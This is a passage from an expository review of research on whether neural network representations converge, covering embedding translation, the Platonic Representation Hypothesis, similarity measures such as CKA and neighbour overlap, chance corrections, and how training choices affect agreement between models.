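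It also shows that the shared geometry is far from exact. For encoders with different backbones, the average cosine between a translated vector and the true one was only 0.49 to 0.60, an angle of 53 to 61 degrees. This is enough to identify a text, because the best of 8,191 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.14. Real texts resemble one another more than random directions do, but a cosine of 0.5 can still stand out. The right text can therefore rank first among thousands even when the spaces differ greatly. Subtracting the average vector also lowers these cosines, and part of the gap may come from imperfect matching. Comparing a rotation with a general linear map, both fitted to true pairs, would show how much of the gap comes from stretching.

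### Shared geometry or shared text

Roeder and colleagues' theorem would allow the representations of models that make identical predictions to differ by any invertible linear map, so it doesn't explain why a near-rotation works so well. Similar training objectives may be part of the reason. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple linear network that the training procedure determines whether distances agree between runs. In another simple model, they prove that two learners with different contrastive objectives (which train a model to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones) agree on the order of distances but not on their values. Several of the predictions failed in their experiments on trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions, so this explanation is tentative.

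Shared text is another possible reason. Jha and colleagues describe their encoders as having different training data, but they do not measure how much the data overlap. Large text collections often draw on the same websites, and two encoders that learned from the same passages could acquire the same associations between topics. Both translation methods also received passages from a single collection, so the two clouds contain similar mixtures of topics, which the matching relies on. The weaker results on medical records might mean that the encoders share less geometry for medical text, or only that vec2vec's nonlinear translator didn't learn to handle it. Applying Dar's near-rotation to the same records would help distinguish these explanations.

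Work with other kinds of data suggests that unpaired translation doesn't require shared text. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports that rotations found without paired samples can translate between embeddings of different people's brain responses to photographs, though people share anatomy and much of their visual experience. Translation between images and text seems harder. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) makes it more reliable by first combining several encoders of each kind. This step relies on all the image encoders processing the same images and all the text encoders processing the same texts. *DuoJEPA* (2026) suggests that two encoders trained on the same samples may differ by little more than an arbitrary rotation. The shared samples partly explain that similarity.

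An experiment could measure the effect of shared text by training pairs of encoders from scratch, with the same objective and architecture, on collections whose overlap ranges from complete to none. If unpaired translation worked equally well with no overlap, training on the same passages could not explain its success. The encoders would still have learned from people writing in the same language about the same topics, so their agreement could reflect how people describe the world as well as the world itself. Repeating the experiment with recordings that people neither wrote nor selected, such as measurements from weather stations in different regions, would remove much of that influence.

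## Tests of whether models converge on one representation

Nearly all the encoders in these translation experiments process text. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues make the much broader claim that networks with different objectives and different data, including image and text networks, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who know the world only from shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and captions are the shadows, and a good enough learner would recover the reality that casts them.

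If this is right, vision models trained only on images and language models trained only on text should increasingly represent the same things as similar. In 2026, several groups re-examined the evidence using mostly the same kinds of models and reached different conclusions. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about how much must match for two representations to count as the same.

### The original test

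Huh and colleagues first compared the representations of 78 vision models. Models that did well on many visual tasks had similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The vision models processed the pictures and the language models processed the captions. For each item, the test listed the ten other items with the nearest picture vectors and the ten with the nearest caption vectors. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. The highest score was 0.16, so the two lists shared 1.6 of ten neighbours on average. Chance would give about 0.01 with the 1,024 items in the test. The paper leaves open whether the gap between 0.16 and a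 perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

They also give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for only a few tasks, larger networks are more likely to get close to the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. These reasons apply to general-purpose models, so a system that only has to keep a car in its lane might do well with a representation that no other system shares.

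### Two measures of agreement

The dispute depends on how the measures work. Suppose two models represent the same n items, and let Nᵢ and N′ᵢ be the sets of the k items nearest to item i in each model. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of neighbours in common:

overlap = (1/nk) Σᵢ |Nᵢ ∩ N′ᵢ|.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the dot products between items instead. We subtract the average vector in each model, and let K and L be the resulting tables of dot products between all pairs of items. Then

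CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

Both scores are 1 for identical representations. As an example, let three models X, Y and Z each place five items on a line. (The published tests usually scale every vector to length 1 first, which the example skips.)

| Model | a | b | c | d | e | Overlap with X (k = 1) | CKA with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
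| Z | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.99 |

Y differs from X only in the position of e. Moving e changes four of the ten distances but not their order from shortest to longest, so every item keeps its neighbours. Neighbour overlap depends only on that order. Z swaps b and c, which gives every item except e a new nearest neighbour. The swap hardly changes CKA, because e's distance from the other items dominates the dot products. Z is therefore more similar to X than Y is by CKA, but much less similar by neighbour overlap.

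Both measures, like the correlations of colour distances, are unaffected by rotation, so they give no evidence about shared axes. For example, both scores stay the same if X's line is placed at an angle in a plane, with b at (0.6, 0.8) and e at (24, 32).

Stretching some directions more than others can change both scores, even though the next layer can often compensate for a stretch. A measure that stayed the same under every invertible linear map would avoid this, but Kornblith and colleagues proved that it could not distinguish models in which the items' vectors are linearly independent, which can happen whenever there are at least as many dimensions as items. Among the model pairs in one of the 2026 studies, the number of dimensions ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of items, so this problem would affect many real comparisons.

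Shi and colleagues rank the tests by strength, calling one test stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Exact agreement on all distances implies agreement on their order, which in turn implies agreement on every set of neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse, as Y shows for the first implication. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims agreement at the strongest level, but the main evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the weakest level.

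### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Unrelated representations do not have a CKA of zero. If p and q are the effective numbers of directions in which the two models' vectors vary, the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the items is

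√(pq) / (n − 1).

With 1,024 items, the chance level is 0.10 if both numbers are 100 and 0.39 if both are 400, so wider models tend to score higher by chance. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is k/(n − 1) regardless of width.

Depth has a similar effect because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 288 chances of a high score, and comparing a 24-layer model with an 80-layer model gives 1,920.

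Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions among the pictures and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. They do this many times and set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 items from Wikipedia. Linear CKA's correlation with the ranking of the language models by capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, which is weaker but still positive, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive mainly to short distances showed no alignment after the correction, so the models seem to share neighbours but not the distances to them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis,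 which holds that models converge only on which items are near each other. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis and say that they have found little evidence for global convergence, not that they have disproved it.

Shi and colleagues trace part of the lost trend to correcting a maximum over layers. The threshold for the best match follows whichever pair of layers has the highest chance level, which need not be the pair that actually agrees best. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, and a larger one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.45. After the correction, the scores are 0.29 and 0.18, so the order has reversed. They measured the rank correlation between model size and CKA in four families of language models:

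| Family | Best layers, uncorrected | Best layers, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The corrected trend kept its sign in all four families when middle layers or last layers were compared instead of the best-matching layers. Global convergence therefore remains an open question. But the trends are uncertain, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

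How the vectors are prepared matters even more. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. After subtracting the average shuffled score, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer are 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with clipping, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it. Neighbour overlap holds up after correction for chance, but its trend in this family reverses without clipping. If the clipping is applied to individual coordinates, it also depends on the axes, so the published scores are only approximately unchanged by rotation. Clipping may make such a difference because language models have a few coordinates with extreme values.

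### Larger test sets

In a set of a thousand items, each item has few others like it. If only two pictures show cars, they will probably be neighbours in both models. With a million items, a car picture's nearest neighbour in a vision model might be another car in the same pose, while its caption's nearest neighbour in a language model might be another caption naming the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agreement holds in larger sets. It compared a vision model, DINOv2, with a language model, OpenLLaMA, searching for neighbours among up to 15 million items.

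| Neighbours counted | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

In the examples they inspected, many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that their filter had missed. Two vision models or two language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets, so the fall is not inevitable. When they counted the nearest 1% of each set as neighbours, so that the number of neighbours grew with the set, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure but arrange the details differently.

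Shi and colleagues accept the measurement but draw a narrower conclusion. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 items but less than a millionth of 15 million, so the two results come from different tests and do not contradict each other. In their own experiment with up to 16,384 pictures, overlap depended mainly on the proportion of items counted. When the proportions were equal, scores for 100 neighbours were within 4% of those for 10. This explains why overlap falls as the set grows, but it doesn't restore the original hypothesis, because two copies of one representation would agree at every scale.

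Koepke and colleagues also tested whether better language models still agree more with vision models. They used the original 1,024 items and 55 language models, including many newer ones. When they measured language models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not follow the old trend. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models less accurately than the newer models' average did. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. The April 2026 abstract said the trend "does not hold for newer models", and the revised version says it saturates. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend persists if the captions are clean and informative enough, though agreement between vision and language remains far below agreement within one modality.

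Short captions could lower the measured agreement between vision and language models by leaving out some of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions raise the score. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, and found that the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, two vision models still agreed much better with each other than either did with a language model. Missing information in the captions therefore seems to explain only part of the gap.

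The assumption that each picture has one caption is also a problem. Adding more captions for the same picture lowers the overlap, because a caption's nearest neighbours are then often other captions of that picture, while the picture's neighbours are still other pictures. Koepke and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the measure, not as evidence that the models differ.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

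The contrast between local and global agreement mixes two questions, because the local measure, neighbour overlap, ignores the sizes of distances, while the global measure, CKA, depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by adding a global measure that ignores the sizes of distances. The measure builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items, and counts the links that the two trees share. In the example, X's tree has the links ab, bc, cd and de, and Z's has ac, bc, bd and de, so they share two of four.

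They found that shared links, like shared neighbours, generally increase with the models' capability, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. They then required the distances to match as well, by giving each shared link or neighbour the weight

exp(−|log(d/d′)| / τ),

where d and d′ are its lengths in the two models after a rescaling, and a smaller τ is stricter. Stricter settings lowered the scores and flattened the trend, both for neighbours and for trees. You and colleagues conclude that the important distinction is between relations and distances, and not between local and global.

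The stricter settings, however, require lengths to match very closely. If two lengths differ by 1%, the weight is 0.99 at τ = 1, 0.37 at τ = 0.01, and practically zero at τ = 0.0001. Because the weights never exceed 1, the scores have to fall as τ shrinks, and a general fall towards zero would also flatten the trend. Applying the same measure to two vision models would show how closely one could reasonably expect distances to agree.

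Shi and colleagues question whether the tree is a global measure. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, provided no two distances are equal. In X, the nearest-neighbour links are ab, cd and de, and only bc connects separate groups. Across 136 pairs of a vision and a language model, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links, so the tree result largely repeats the neighbour result. The other links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but whether this agreement grows with model size is unresolved.

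They also checked whether vision and language models might order all distances the same way but on different scales, as X and Y do. They fitted one model's squared distances to the other's, first with a straight line and then with any increasing curve. The curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the difference. So the models differ in which items they represent as more alike, not just in how much more alike. This difference in order is more direct evidence against the full Platonic claim than a low CKA is, because no change of scale could remove it.

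### Sparse attributes as the shared part

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that models might share a set of attributes for each object, even if they do not share a geometry. On their account, each object has a few attributes from a long list, and every model represents the object as a weighted sum of directions for those same attributes, plus noise. The directions and weights differ between models.

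This would explain why models agree more on which objects are neighbours than on the distances between them. Suppose every object has four attributes with perpendicular directions, and each weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. Two objects that share three attributes have a dot product of at least 3 × 0.4² = 0.48, while two that share one have a dot product of at most 0.6² = 0.36. The first pair is more similar in every such model, but the dot products vary between models.

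Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 30 representations from text, image and combined models, and compared the sparse codes instead of the original vectors. Neighbour overlap was usually higher for the codes, especially between models of different kinds. When they matched features one to one across models, the codes correlated far more strongly than they did when the objects were shuffled. This is evidence of shared feature directions, which comparing distances could not provide. Sparse autoencoders have known weaknesses, though, including features that change with the random seed. Subtracting each model's average vector also raised agreement for every pair. Part of the gain from sparse codes may have the same source, because the researchers discarded features that were active on more than 10% of inputs.

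They also found that text models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The shortfall in agreement was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency, as one would expect if each model estimates a word's representation from a limited number of examples. The pattern remained when they looked only at words of one grammatical type. The models they tested had at most 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of this holds for the largest models.

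### How training affects agreement

Huh and colleagues support their hypothesis with an argument about an idealised world, which consists of a series of separate events. Each kind of data records every event in its own code, and no two events have the same code. A contrastive learner whose matching pairs are observations that occur close together then does best if

f(x)·f(x′) = PMI(x, x′) + constant,

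where PMI is the pointwise mutual information from the colour comparison. Since the codes are one-to-one, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the two events do, and so do the two corresponding sentences. The picture model and the text model therefore have the same dot products, apart from a constant that cancels in the distances. They can differ only by a rotation and a shift of the origin.

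Real models fall short of these conditions. Bangachev and colleagues point out that how often things occur together may differ between datasets. They add that networks with at most a few thousand dimensions could store the relations among billions of items only if those relations had a simple structure, and they know of no evidence for one. It is also unclear why a language model trained to predict the next word should behave like a contrastive learner. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models of two kinds of data coincide up to rotation if both kinds depict one world and training treats the same states of that world as matching pairs. A text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned with vision better than language models 660 times larger. If this result holds up, making a model larger does little to make up for an unsuitable objective.

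Shi and colleagues analyse two simple cases that show in more detail what repeated training reproduces. The first is a linear autoencoder, which encodes an input with one matrix, the encoder, and reconstructs it with another, the decoder. The decoder can undo any invertible linear map of the code, so the data do not determine the code's geometry. Under plain gradient descent, the geometry depends on the starting weights. In experiments with 48 pairs of runs at each sample size, no pair agreed closely enough on neighbours, distances or CKA, however much data the runs had. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. Small starting weights also produced agreement, as did making the decoder the transpose of the encoder. With enough data, runs under each of these procedures, including plain gradient descent, agreed reliably on which properties of the inputs a linear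 readout could recover. An invertible linear map preserves exactly these properties.

The second case involves two contrastive learners with different objectives, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss. Both learn the same relations, but if one arrives at a squared distance D, the other arrives at

2(1 − exp(−D/2t)),

where t is a setting called the temperature. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same, but the second is no longer twice the first. In the experiment, none of 96 pairs agreed on the complete order of distances among eight test items after about 270 million examples, and 94 did after about 17 billion. Their distances, after adjusting for overall scale, still differed with a trillion examples. More data can therefore produce agreement of one kind and never produce another.

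Results from ordinary networks trained on small images contradicted several of these predictions. Pairs of networks trained with different contrastive objectives should have agreed on neighbours, but with 500,000 images all 64 pairs disagreed. An increasing curve should have removed all of the difference left by a straight line, but it removed only 15%. In the experiment on training procedures, networks without weight decay should have disagreed about neighbours, but with 250,000 images all 96 pairs agreed. Shi and colleagues had expected small starting weights to do about as well as weight decay, but they did worse. With weight decay and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed on both neighbours and distances, as predicted. The simple cases show that training choices can decide which kind of agreement recurs, but they do not yet reliably predict which kind will occur in a real network.

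### Shared data or a shared world?

Even perfect agreement between models would not show that they have converged on reality, because they learn from the same human records. Koepke and colleagues say that agreement on broad categories is to be expected when models train on overlapping internet data. Language models usually train on Wikipedia, which also supplied the test items. People photograph what interests them and write captions about what they notice, so both pictures and captions reflect human interests. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware, which could also make models alike.

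The best reply to the objection that models agree because their training documents overlap is that DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA agree more than chance, though DINOv2 learned from pictures without captions and OpenLLaMA learned from text. Overlapping documents can't explain this, because words and pixels have nothing obvious in common except what they are about. Dogs appear near leashes in both photographs and stories because people walk dogs on leashes. On this view, models learn about the world through human records, and finding similar structure in two different kinds of record is evidence of a common source.

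I find no flaw in this answer to the objection about copied documents, but it does not remove the influence of human selection. People with similar eyes and interests choose both what to photograph and what to describe. If the world were full of things that nobody photographs or describes, the records would be the same. The agreement could therefore reflect what people pay attention to and the distinctions that matter to them.

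Scientific models offer a better test because their data depend less on what people notice. Shi and colleagues describe work on interatomic potentials, which are models that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. In one study, the more accurate models had representations closer to those of the best model, but the study did not correct its scores for chance. Another study compared single atoms instead of whole structures and, for some of the same model families, found almost no overlap between the atoms' neighbours in representation space. The evidence so far is encouraging but mixed, and people still choose which materials go into the data.

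The finding about common and rare words is also inconclusive. Models may agree more about common words because their training data contains more evidence about the things those words name, or because it contains more of the same sentences. Separating these explanations would require varying how much text the models share while keeping the number of examples of each word constant.

### What the tests can show about categories

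Most of these tests compare distances or neighbours, and two models can agree on categories while scoring poorly on both. Suppose two models sort n items into the same equal categories of s items each, keep the categories well apart, and arrange the members of each category at random. An item's k nearest neighbours then always come from its own category, and the expected overlap is

k / (s − 1), if k is less than s.

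With 1,024 items in 16 categories of 64, and k = 10, two models that agree perfectly on the broad categories but not at all within them would score 10/63, or 0.16, which is the highest score in the original test. Many weaker kinds of agreement spread over all levels would give the same score, and these cases can't be distinguished from the score alone.

Changing the size of the test set gives a little evidence about how coarse the shared structure is. If models agreed only on a fixed set of broad categories, overlap would fall in inverse proportion to the number of items, because each category would contain more candidates. Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. With fixed categories, it would have fallen to about 0.0014. The models must therefore also agree on some finer distinctions, so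 "coarse" is only roughly right.

Koepke and colleagues used the class labels in ImageNet to look at this more directly. They correlated the two models' distances between class averages and, separately, their distances between pictures of the same class. Between classes, the correlation for vision and language was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the two vision models that agreed least. Within classes, the share was 77% to 85%. Relative to agreement among vision models, agreement is thus nearly as good within classes as between them, which fits poorly with the claim that the models differ mainly in fine detail. For distances between all individual pictures, the share was much lower, at 51% to 58%. Most of these pairs come from different classes, so the models seem to differ most in how individual pictures in one class relate to individual pictures in another.

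Averaging removes much of this variation. *Many to Many Yet Convergent* (2025) reports that averages over several pictures and several captions of one concept align much better than single pictures and captions. This suggests that models place the centres of human categories in similar arrangements. But the experimenters chose the categories before averaging, so the result does not show that either model would have formed them on its own.

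Two models' spanning trees can also share links even when the models group items differently. To divide X into three groups, we cut its two longest links, de and bc, which leaves {a, b}, {c, d} and {e}. The two longest links in Z are also de and bc, but cutting them leaves {a, c}, {b, d} and {e}. The trees share only the links we cut, so none of the links within the groups match. If we divide each model into two groups instead, we cut only de, and the groups are identical.

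A direct test would let each model group the items on its own, then count how often two items grouped together by one model are also grouped together by the other. It would have to repeat this with different numbers of groups, since X and Z agree about two groups but disagree about three. It would also have to report how stretching the representation changes the groups, because otherwise a shared choice of scale could be mistaken for a shared category. The experiments on colour borders came closer to this than the Platonic tests do, since they checked where a network divides a continuous range. None of the studies in this dispute yet includes a comparable test for the thousands of everyday categories that pictures and captions share.
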